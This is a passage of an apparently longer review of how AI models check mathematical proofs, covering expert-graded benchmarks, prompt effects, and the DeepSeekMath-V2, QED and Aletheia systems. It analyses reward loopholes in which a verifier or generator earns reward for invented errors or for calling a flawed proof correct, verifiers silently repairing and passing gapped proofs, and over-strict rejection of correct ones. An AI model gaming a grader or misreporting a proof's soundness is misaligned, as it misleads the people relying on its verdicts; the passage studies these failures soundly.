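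*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, whereas 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. Jev's different design evidently did not make its errors independent of the language models' errors, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that much of this agreement could come from noisy human labels or from judges that are all slightly stricter than the human raters.

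No study seems to have directly measured how often different models make the same wrong step in a proof. The TCS-Bench results allow a cruder calculation of how often two runs fail on the same theorem. The two Gemini runs failed on 138 and 135 of the 300 theorems. If those failures were independent, both runs would have failed on about 62 theorems. They both failed on 83, a correlation of 0.28. Differences in difficulty between theorems could explain the extra overlap, and the count does not show whether the two proofs of any theorem failed in the same place.

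Other studies classify the errors in proofs. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found that eight proofs failed because each relied on an important claim it never justified, but one model wrote all eight. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) examines whether different models show a similar mix of error types. Even an identical mix would not show that the models make the same mistakes, because two models can both skip steps often without ever skipping the same one.

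A direct test would have several models attempt the same theorems and have experts mark the first wrong step in each proof. Counting every wrong line would overstate the overlap, since one early mistake can make many later lines wrong. The experimenter would then show each wrong proof to all the models, as Jin and colleagues did with wrong answers about medical images.

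## How well models find errors in proofs that experts have graded

Two models can agree that a proof is correct and both be wrong, so measuring how well either one checks proofs requires a verdict from another source. For proofs written in prose, the best verdicts come from experts. Experts have graded thousands of AI-written proofs of competition problems, but fewer of university-level problems and very few of research problems.

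### Competition proofs

The earliest large set of expert-graded proofs is *The Open Proof Corpus*, with 5,062 proofs by six models. About 84% of its problems are at high-school level. The 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time.

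Models then judged 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. GPT-4.1 matched it 61.4% of the time, which is worse than rejecting every proof (64%). Some of GPT-5's disagreements were presumably the graders' mistakes. Correcting for those, again assuming independence, gives GPT-5 an error rate of about 6%, close to the human figure. Both estimates are probably too low, because a reader is more likely to miss an error that another reader has missed.

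On 560 harder proofs, from the Putnam undergraduate competition, GPT-5 fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.4% to 70.9%, while o4-mini stayed at 83.8%. Giving the judges a correct solution to compare against hardly helped, with changes across eight models ranging from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7. Having one correct proof apparently does little to help a model find the error in a different one.

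Models did better at comparing proofs than at judging them one at a time. On hard competition problems, a single proof by o4-mini was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs and graded each separately to choose one, the chosen proof was correct 36% of the time. When it instead compared the eight in pairs and ranked them, this rose to 47%. However, ranking always selects a proof, so it can't show whether all eight are wrong.

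### Ability or instructions

Later studies more often report whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong proofs or by rejecting correct ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. A verifier that accepts every proof, or rejects every proof, scores 50%.

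They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs, with three standard prompts. Average balanced accuracy ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the two large ones, but accepted 13.3 percentage points more of the wrong ones. (Naik and colleagues call these acceptances false negatives, not false positives.)

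The smaller models were also up to 25 points less self-consistent, meaning they gave the same verdict three times in a row less often. A self-consistent model can still repeat a wrong verdict.

Prompt wording affected even the strongest models. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points and made models in general reject many correct proofs. With a more open prompt, small models tended either to repeat the flawed inference and approve it, or to fill in the missing argument themselves and pass the proof as if it had included that argument.

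Naik and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that would stop models from filling gaps in the proofs they check. The agent tested prompts on gpt-oss-120b with 140 wrong proofs and produced 12, each asking for a different kind of check. One makes use of the gap-filling habit by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairing. The model found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of the prompts, and in 108 with the strictest prompt alone.

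That result overstates the model's ability as a verifier. Some of the prompts also led it to reject many correct proofs, up to 37.3% for a single prompt, and a rule that rejects a proof if any prompt produces an objection would reject at least as many. The evaluation was also somewhat circular, because gpt-oss-120b itself judged whether its objections matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions of the errors, and the researchers checked only 15 of those descriptions.

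A second search therefore looked for a usable combination. The resulting method calls the model 12 times with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. Naik and colleagues report gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency. (Their figures for Qwen3.5-35B on one set, 75.5% before and 85.2% after, give a slightly larger accuracy gain of 9.7 points.) Running the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, and merging all the instructions into one prompt brought almost no improvement, so the benefit came from checking the proof several times for different things.

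So weak verifiers miss errors partly because their instructions are too general. With better instructions, the same model finds errors that it misses when asked a general question, even though it knows no more mathematics. Similarly, Nie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b caught far more errors when it searched a proof part by part than when it voted repeatedly on the whole proof.

But instructions did not close the gap completely. On the IMO set, part of which was used to tune the prompts, gpt-oss-120b accepted 14% of wrong proofs with the full combination, while GPT-5.2 accepted 5% with one prompt. GPT-5.2 might also have improved with the combination, but Naik and colleagues did not try it. The 12 error-finding prompts worked much less well on Qwen3.5-35B, which flagged 90 of the 140 wrong proofs and gave the expected reason for about 76.

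Other kinds of instruction change little. Telling a model how strictly to grade, for example, seems to help less than telling it where to look. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, the correlation between its grades and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67.

### University-level proofs

For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a university contest. Annotators with PhD-level training read each proof in full and marked its first fatal error, meaning one that invalidates the whole argument. They also recorded recoverable errors, such as a slip in notation. If they had stopped at the first error of any kind, they would often have recorded a trivial one and missed the fatal one.

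The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. The last column shows a stricter version, in which a verifier gets full credit for rejecting a wrong proof only if it identifies the errors the experts found, and half credit if it objects to something else.

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | F1, verdict only | F1 with reasons |
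|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 78.4% | 26.2% | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
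| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 61.3% | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The best score with reasons, 65.1, is therefore not the share of errors a model detected. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 rejected nearly three quarters of the wrong proofs. Suppose a generator were right 30% of the time and the models accepted and rejected its proofs at the same rates as here. The share of accepted proofs that are correct would then rise to 56% with checking by GPT-5.5, but only to 40% with checking by Claude Opus 4.8.

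The rates probably don't apply to ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose difficult cases. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B judge each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. This removed proofs with obvious errors, but would also have removed any wrong proof that the model accepted every time. The benchmark may therefore leave out some of the errors that other models are most likely to miss too.

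The labels are also strict. A proof with only a recoverable error counts as wrong, so a lenient human referee might pass some of the "wrong proofs accepted". The annotators also saw model-written assessments, which could have anchored their judgement even though Kong and colleagues told them not to trust these.

Gonzalez and colleagues' results suggest that selecting hard-to-check proofs doesn't fully explain why models miss errors. They did not select proofs this way, and their judges had a marking scheme for each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro still passed 38.0% of the proofs that experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

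Models that are good at proving theorems are not always strict verifiers. Claude Opus 4.8 proved more of the undergraduate problems than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and as many of the qualifying-exam problems, yet it accepted wrong proofs at more than twice the rate. Kong and colleagues compared proving and verifying across all 11 configurations on 31 qualifying-exam problems. Better provers tended to reject more wrong proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but also to accept fewer correct ones (−0.49).

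Training on expert grades can help a model reject more wrong proofs and accept more correct ones. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, rewarding it for finding the right error as well as for reaching the right verdict. On 94 proofs held back from training, the share of wrong proofs it accepted fell from 48.4% to 23.0%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted rose from 76.1% to 81.4%. When all eight separate passes had to accept a proof, the share of wrong proofs accepted fell to 15.0%. The passes tended to accept the same wrong proofs, since almost none would have been accepted by all eight if the errors had been independent.

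Such gains may not extend to different kinds of proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* also includes a small model trained on human grades, which improved by 13 points on proofs like those in its training set but by only 3 on the Putnam proofs.

### Missed errors and rejected proofs

One example from Kong and colleagues is an AI-written proof that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. The proof uses calculus to show that a shortest curve must have constant curvature, and so must be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts marked this last step as fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The series argument had the same gap, since it calculated what a limit must be without proving that the limit exists. The proof about the circle also mixes up two sign conventions, which the experts marked as recoverable.

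Verifiers most often miss gaps of this general kind. Of the 112 wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 51 contained an unjustified leap and 14 left out a case or another necessary part of the argument. Another 15 had a mistake in calculation, 11 misread the problem and 11 referred to the wrong earlier step. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 wrong proofs, and leaps and incomplete arguments again accounted for more than half of them.

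GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. Kong and colleagues describe verifiers flagging a standard approximation because the proof didn't repeat its routine derivation. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 correct proofs, but five of those rejections came from misinterpreting a legitimate convention. One type of mistake is to reject a definition for using closed intervals instead of open ones, although both lead to the same object.

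Models miss unjustified leaps and reject harmless omissions when they misjudge what a proof may leave out. A stricter prompt can make them miss fewer leaps but reject more harmless omissions, as happened with GPT-5.2 in Naik and colleagues' study.

The right level of strictness also depends on the subject. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, several judges scored proofs in combinatorics too high, by as much as 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, where experts let routine steps pass, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 too low.

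### Research proofs, one step at a time

Research proofs often rely on results that the verifier doesn't know well, and a confident passage can make a false one look standard. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Yifeng Sun calls this "context poisoning" and proposes a method to prevent it. An agent splits the proof into single deductions and writes each out in more detail. For every step it must list what the step depends on:

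- statements from the proof itself that are still in force at that point ($\Gamma$);
- results from outside the proof, each with its exact wording and either a proof or a precise source ($\Sigma$);
- routine background, such as elementary algebra ($\mathcal{T}$).

The step passes only if its conclusion follows from these lists. In the false proof about series, the agent would have to justify the claim that the sum of the $a_n$ is at least the sum of $c/n$. Comparing the lists would show that the proof gives $a_n \geq c/n$ for infinitely many $n$, while the exact wording of the outside result, the comparison test, requires the inequality for all $n$ from some point on.

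The agent may not replace the author's inference with a better one. This rule is meant to prevent the silent repairs that Naik and colleagues observed. To call a step flawed, the agent must name a specific false statement or invalid inference, then investigate whether the objection is correct. It accepts the proof if every step passes, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five rounds in a row. These restrictions are only instructions. The agent still has access to the whole proof, and no program checks that it follows the rules.

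Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge, 11 correct and 10 wrong, running each setup three times. To get credit for a wrong proof, a verifier also had to locate the error.

| Method | Correct proofs accepted (of 11) | Wrong proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
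| Codex with GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Full step-level method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The wrong proof that only the full method caught concerns a quantity from topology called the compactly supported Euler characteristic. The proof treats it as established fact that this quantity always doubles when one space covers another twice, but the rule fails for some infinite spaces. Having to find a source for the rule should expose the error.

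The comparison gives little support to Sun's claim that the restrictions are indispensable. Checking the proof one sentence at a time, without the three lists, gave the same total score. With the lists, the model caught one more wrong proof but misjudged one more correct proof. Even if the ten wrong proofs were a random sample, catching all of them would be compatible with a false acceptance rate as high as 26%.

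The 21 proofs were not a random sample. Nine of the 11 correct proofs came from Google's Aletheia system, while nine of the ten wrong ones came from other models, so differences in style could have helped a verifier tell them apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all 21 correctly when Sun used a one-line prompt asking it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussion of First Proof, which would mean the test is contaminated. Otherwise, the one-line prompt did better than the elaborate method.

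The full method rejected three correct proofs because of unstated conventions. Two of them divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which could be zero under the definition given. Experts in the area assume these entries are positive. Whether a proof should state that assumption is partly a matter of taste, which limits how precise any score at this level can be.

The best model's score on First Proof's second batch of ten problems is similarly uncertain. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that it solved six, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports "six or seven".

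### Results by author

If a model's verifier inherits its blind spots, it should accept more wrong proofs from that model than other verifiers do. Naik and colleagues, Kong and colleagues and Sun all pool their verifiers' results across authors, so none of their figures can test this. *The Open Proof Corpus* does report how accurately each of four models judged proofs by itself and by the other three:

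| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average accuracy on the others' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% | 80.3% |
| Average | 80.5% | 84.4% |

Three of the four models were least accurate when judging their own proofs. On average, accuracy was 3.9 points lower on a model's own proofs than on others'. Differences in judges' ability or in how hard each author's proofs are to judge can't alone explain this gap, because every judge marked proofs by every author. But each underlying figure has a margin of error of three to five points, and the fourth model, Qwen3-235B, was more accurate on its own proofs.

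The table also doesn't show which mistakes the judges made. If models have inherited blind spots, they should accept too many of their own wrong proofs, but lower accuracy could just as well come from rejecting too many correct ones. Gonzalez and colleagues compared grades instead of accuracy and found almost no favouritism within model families. This is compatible with the lower accuracy, because a judge that accepted more of its own wrong proofs and also rejected more of its own correct ones would be less accurate but give about the same average grade.

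## Proof systems with built-in critics

In a proof system with a built-in verifier, the generator rewrites its proof in response to the verifier's objections until the proof passes or the budget runs out. This gives the generator many chances to produce a wrong proof that the verifier accepts. DeepSeekMath-V2, QED and Aletheia all work this way, and each used a single model as both generator and verifier in its best-documented runs.

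### Training a model to grade

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the AI company DeepSeek that writes and grades proofs in prose. The researchers began with the verifier, which grades the proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions, had an earlier model write proofs and refine them over several rounds, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scored 0.

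The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique and gives its own score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score was $s$, its reward is

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a wrong proof 0 earns full marks even if the errors it lists do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the critiques too, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. It checks whether the errors in a critique are real and whether they justify the score. Its grade, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became a third factor:

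$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

After the verifier was trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, the average grade of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. However, the meta-verifier also awarded those grades, so some of the rise may reflect critiques that merely look convincing. The verifier's scores for the proofs were about as accurate as before.

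### Paying the generator to admit errors

Shao and colleagues then trained a generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by making the self-assessment part of what the generator is rewarded for. The generator writes a proof followed by a critique of it, with a score $s'$. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$ and grades the critique. The reward is

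$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

If the layout is right and the critique gets full marks, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

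A generator with a bad proof gets a higher reward if it admits the proof is bad, and a higher one still if it repairs the proof before answering. But the incentive for caution is fairly weak. Suppose the verifier has a 60% chance of giving a proof 1 and a 40% chance of giving it 0. The generator would receive, on average, 60% of the 0.24 available for accurate self-scoring if it claimed a score of 1, but only 40% if it claimed 0. It therefore maximises its reward by claiming a score of 1, despite the 40% chance that the proof fails.

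A bigger weakness is that every reward in the table depends on the verifier's verdict on the proof, not on whether the proof is correct. If a proof contains an error that the verifier misses, calling the proof correct earns more (1.00) than pointing out the error and scoring the proof 0 (0.76).

### Labelling proofs without people

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new graded examples to learn from. Mathematicians could not grade them fast enough, so Shao and colleagues automated the work:

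1. The verifier writes $n$ separate critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, the model judges $m$ times whether the problem is real. The critique counts as valid if most of these judgements confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof gets that score as its label. If no objection holds up, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the training set.

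This procedure replaced human graders completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

Repetition is very effective against errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each critique independently finds a given error with probability 10%, the chance that 64 critiques all miss it is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. If the verifier never detects an error, more critiques do not help. The procedure labels the wrong proof as correct, and the next version of the verifier is rewarded for accepting it. The judgements in step 2 cannot catch the error, because they examine only errors that a critique has reported.

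### What could stop a shared error

The generator and verifier share almost all their training. In each round, the generator starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of both. The early expert grades taught the model to recognise many kinds of error, and repeated checking also teaches it to recognise errors that it catches only occasionally. The automated rounds would not teach it to recognise an error that it always misses, unless one of the quality checks happened to find that error.

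Outside graders would have to determine whether such errors became common. On the hardest problems, the final model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. In every round, it paired each of the 64 best-scoring proofs with eight critiques and wrote one new proof for each proof-critique pair, for a total of 512. It stopped after 16 rounds or as soon as a proof passed all 64 checks.

Passing 64 checks is weaker evidence that a proof is correct after a search of this size. Sixteen rounds can produce more than 8,000 new proofs. If each had an error that any one check had a 10% chance of finding, about ten would pass all 64 by luck.

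The results suggest that the generator and verifier rarely missed the same errors. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each of 24 competition problems and judged that the model had fully solved five of six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. All 20 solutions had passed the 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. A large shared blind spot would probably have produced wrong proofs with perfect scores. A small one could easily go unnoticed in 24 problems, and the model had also trained on the same kind of problem.

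Other comparisons in the paper are weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five categories of a 91-problem set, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to satisfy it. The same verifier also graded a test in which the model picked the best of its 32 attempts at each problem. The chosen proofs scored well above average, but the model and the verifier had the same training in judging proofs, so they would be expected to agree whether or not the proofs were correct.

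### QED's two stages of checking

QED, by An and colleagues, uses commercial coding agents rather than a newly trained model. It relies on instructions and on controlling what each agent sees. For a hard problem, one agent plans the intermediate claims and records which claims depend on which. A prover then writes a complete proof that follows the plan. The verifier receives the original problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's reasoning or earlier drafts.

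The prover reads the verifier's report on each draft before writing the next. Another agent, the regulator, reads the same report and decides whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start again with a new plan.

The verifier works in two stages, because An and colleagues found that an agent with everything to check at once missed important errors. The structural stage checks that:

- the statement proved matches the original problem word for word;
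- the proof covers every part of the problem and contains a real argument, not a sketch or a survey of the literature;
- every cited theorem appears in its source with the same wording, and the proof meets all its conditions;
- the proof's declared subgoals add up to the main claim without going in a circle;
- the proof obeys any extra rules that an expert has supplied.

Only a proof that passes all of these reaches the step-by-step stage. For each assertion, the verifier lists what it depends on, checks the inference and any calculation, and marks it pass, fail or uncertain. The prover must tag every difficult original step and write it out in full. The verifier looks for vague words such as "obviously" inside the tags, and for difficult steps that have no tag.

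Together, the stages cover all four kinds of error described earlier. Usually only the step-by-step stage can catch a false or missing step, and it still depends on the verifier recognising the error while reading the proof.

### The same model, with better results

In their earliest attempts, An and colleagues found that separate calls to one model missed flaws in proofs. They blame reasoning habits that the prover and verifier shared, but give no error rates for this period. The finished system, QED, can use a different model as the verifier, but in the runs with the best record, GPT-5.5 was both prover and verifier.

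A difference in training therefore cannot explain the improvement, but a stronger model, the two stages or the strict format for proofs could. An and colleagues removed some components of the system while working on two problems in probability. Without the citation check, one draft relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Without the tags, the prover worked out a lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. Without the planning agent, the prover kept switching strategy and never finished.

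These trials show what the components are for, but two problems are too few to measure how much each one helps. An and colleagues also never tested whether the verifier becomes more lenient when it sees the prover's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning is easy and sensible, but QED adds no evidence about its effect to the mixed results from controlled tests of fresh context.

### Seventeen acceptances and no known errors

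Seven experts or expert groups contributed 18 research projects, some of them famous open problems. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, QED's verifier checked 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The contributing experts approved all 17.

Seventeen is a small number. If a share $x$ of all the proofs that the verifier accepts were wrong, the chance of seeing 17 correct ones in a row would be $(1-x)^{17}$. This falls to 5% when

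$$x = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.16.$$

At the usual 95% level, the record is compatible with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being wrong, or one in six.

Even that bound assumes that the 17 proofs are independent tests. An and colleagues list 13 successful runs that used the planning agent, ten of them from a single project on lower bounds for fluid equations. Proofs from one project are likely to use similar methods, so a verifier that checks one correctly will probably check the others correctly too. If the 17 proofs were only as informative as eight independent ones, the bound would rise to 31%.

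All 17 proofs that the verifier accepted were correct. An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of zero, but it is a measure of precision. The false acceptance rate depends on how many wrong proofs the verifier saw, and they report no expert review of the 197 it rejected. If all 197 were wrong, the 95% upper bound on the false acceptance rate is 1.5%. If 34 of them were correct, precision would still be perfect, but the verifier would have accepted only 17 of 51 correct proofs. A verifier that strict might still suit a user who wants very few errors, but rejecting correct proofs wastes money, since the runs cost between about \$50 and \$1,000 per solved project.

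Experts were well placed to judge at least some of the accepted proofs. The specialist who contributed a problem in algebraic geometry had already proved the theorem but not yet published the proof, and so knew that the statement was true. QED found a different argument, and the specialist could be fairly sure that it had not been copied from the published literature.

One success outside the 214 candidates needed more help. A group working on inverse problems asked QED for a function satisfying a list of conditions, with Claude Opus 4.6 as both prover and verifier. The verifier accepted a proof in the first round, but the group found that it covered only a degenerate case because their conditions had been too weak. They strengthened the conditions, and QED found a function that met them. An and colleagues reasonably attribute the first answer to a fault in the question, since comparing a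 proof with the problem word for word cannot reveal that the problem's conditions are too weak.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

That kind of mismatch turned up on a much larger scale when Google DeepMind tested Aletheia, an agent powered by the Gemini Deep Think model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces the agent, and *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes its three-part loop. A generator proposes a solution, and a verifier classifies it as correct, in need of minor fixes, or critically flawed. A correct solution becomes the final output. One that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser and then back to the verifier, while a critically flawed one goes back to the generator, which starts again. Aletheia can search the web to check the literature, and it can report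 that it has failed to solve a problem.

The argument for a separate verifier resembles the one behind QED. A blog post titled *Aletheia* quotes the suggestion that a long reasoning trace can make a wrong solution seem more probable than it is.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia in December 2025 on 700 questions by Paul Erdős that were marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's online database. In practice, that label means little more than that someone looked for a published solution and did not find one.

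| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its verifier let through as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The other 12 answers were too ambiguous to mark, for example because the question was open-ended. Aletheia's precision was 31.5% if a technically correct proof is enough, and 6.5% if the proof must also answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Of the nine correct answers that were not new, Aletheia found five in the literature and apparently rediscovered four.

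The human graders also filtered the answers in stages. Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly, accepting some errors of judgement, to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for a smaller group of experts. Some of the 137 "flawed" answers may have been better than their grade. Five mathematicians also disagreed about one of the best results, on problem 1051. The proof relied on "standard comparison theorems" for an important deduction. Four found this acceptable, the fifth found it too loose, and discussion did not settle the matter. Feng and colleagues used a proof from another run in the paper.

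The four new results are modest. Feng and colleagues think that the right expert could have easily solved any of the problems, except perhaps problem 1051. Their count of new solutions was once nine. It fell because they and other mathematicians found earlier publications, never because someone found a mathematical error. This suggests that the experts' final judgements of correctness were sound, and that novelty was harder to judge.

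### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fifty of the 63 correct proofs answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Most of these cases came from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two ways of combining sequences, and a problem that is hard under one reading may be easy under the other. Bloom's website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. In other cases the website had left something out or copied it wrongly.

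Problem 75 had such a fault in its original source. The problem is to find an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours, although all its finite parts are simple in a certain sense. The website had copied the question accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia answered it correctly using a published theorem. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper. He had stated it correctly elsewhere, with an added limit on the number of vertices.

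A verifier that compares the proof with the supplied statement would approve all 50 of these proofs, correctly by that standard. Catching the mismatch requires information from outside the problem, such as the site's conventions or other papers by Erdős. It would also help if the verifier treated a very easy solution to a supposedly open problem as a warning sign. If the generator and verifier are the same model, they are likely to favour the same reading of an ambiguous term, so common training could plausibly do harm here. The study does not test this because it used no other model on the same problems.

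### A later version of Aletheia

Aletheia's next public test, in February 2026, was the first set of ten First Proof questions. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two improved versions of the agent, A and B, with different Gemini base models. They also added another check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think had to analyse the problem on its own before reading the answer line by line and marking it correct, fixable or wrong. Deep Think rejected one answer outright.

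Both versions submitted answers to the same six of the ten questions. Experts judged four of version A's answers correct and five of version B's, though two of the seven experts consulted on one of B's answers thought it lacked necessary detail. That makes nine correct answers out of 12, compared with 63 out of 200 in the Erdős study. Google's headline result, six problems solved out of six answered, counts only the better answer to each question. The researchers acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose, so this result overstates how reliable Aletheia is without an expert.

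The three failures are of familiar types. One answer, to a topology question, made the mistake about Euler characteristics that only the full step-level method caught in Sun's tests. Aletheia's verifier passed the answer, and the extra check marked it fixable and produced a revised version that was still wrong. So two checks by closely related models missed the error, or at least did not identify it as fatal. Another answer interpreted a technical term in an outdated sense, much like the misreadings of Erdős's questions. Experts judged the third answer, in geometry, inadequate.

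The topology question also took Aletheia by far the most computation. The generator needed much more of it to find a candidate proof, and the candidate needed more rounds to pass the verifier. Each additional round gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong proof, although version B answered the same question correctly.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues write in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that Aletheia is still more prone to error than human experts, even with its verifier, and that it tends to misread ambiguous questions (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

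### Why QED's record looks so much better

All 17 proofs that QED accepted were correct, compared with 31.5% of those Aletheia accepted in the Erdős study. If QED's true precision were also 31.5%, the probability of all 17 being correct would be about three in a billion, so chance cannot explain the gap. But precision is a poor way to compare the two verifiers, because it also depends on how often each system's generator succeeds.

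Counting by problem gives a fairer comparison. Excluding ambiguous answers, Aletheia had no correct proof for 625 of the Erdős problems, and it submitted a wrong proof for 137 of these (22%). QED failed on 13 of its 18 projects, and the GPT-5.5 verifier accepted no wrong proofs for those 13. At Aletheia's rate, 13 failures would include about three wrong acceptances on average, and the chance of none would be $0.78^{13}$, or 4%. QED still does better by this count, but the evidence is much weaker.

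The choice of problems strongly affects these figures. QED solved 28% of its projects, while Aletheia found technically correct proofs for 9% of its problems. If QED had used a verifier no stricter than Aletheia's and accepted three wrong proofs alongside its five solved projects, its precision per project would still have been about 63%, twice Aletheia's. Each solved project also supplied several accepted proofs, so counting proofs instead of projects would give 17 correct and three wrong, or 85%. This calculation is rough because some projects contained several problems, but it suggests that much of the gap has nothing to do with the verifiers.

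Other differences probably explain some of the rest. GPT-5.5 is a newer model than the one behind Aletheia's Erdős run, and Aletheia's precision was much higher two months later, on different problems. QED's verifier also had to look up every citation and compare the wording, while in the Erdős study one answer counted as correct even though it gave invented publication details for a paper that was still unpublished.

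The wording of the problems explains why so few of Aletheia's correct proofs were useful. Aletheia worked on problems posed by Erdős, who died in 1996, so Feng and colleagues had to reconstruct what he meant from his papers. QED's experts wrote their own questions, so they knew the intended meaning and could correct a faulty question, as the group working on inverse problems did.

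## Formal proof checking and the translation from prose to code

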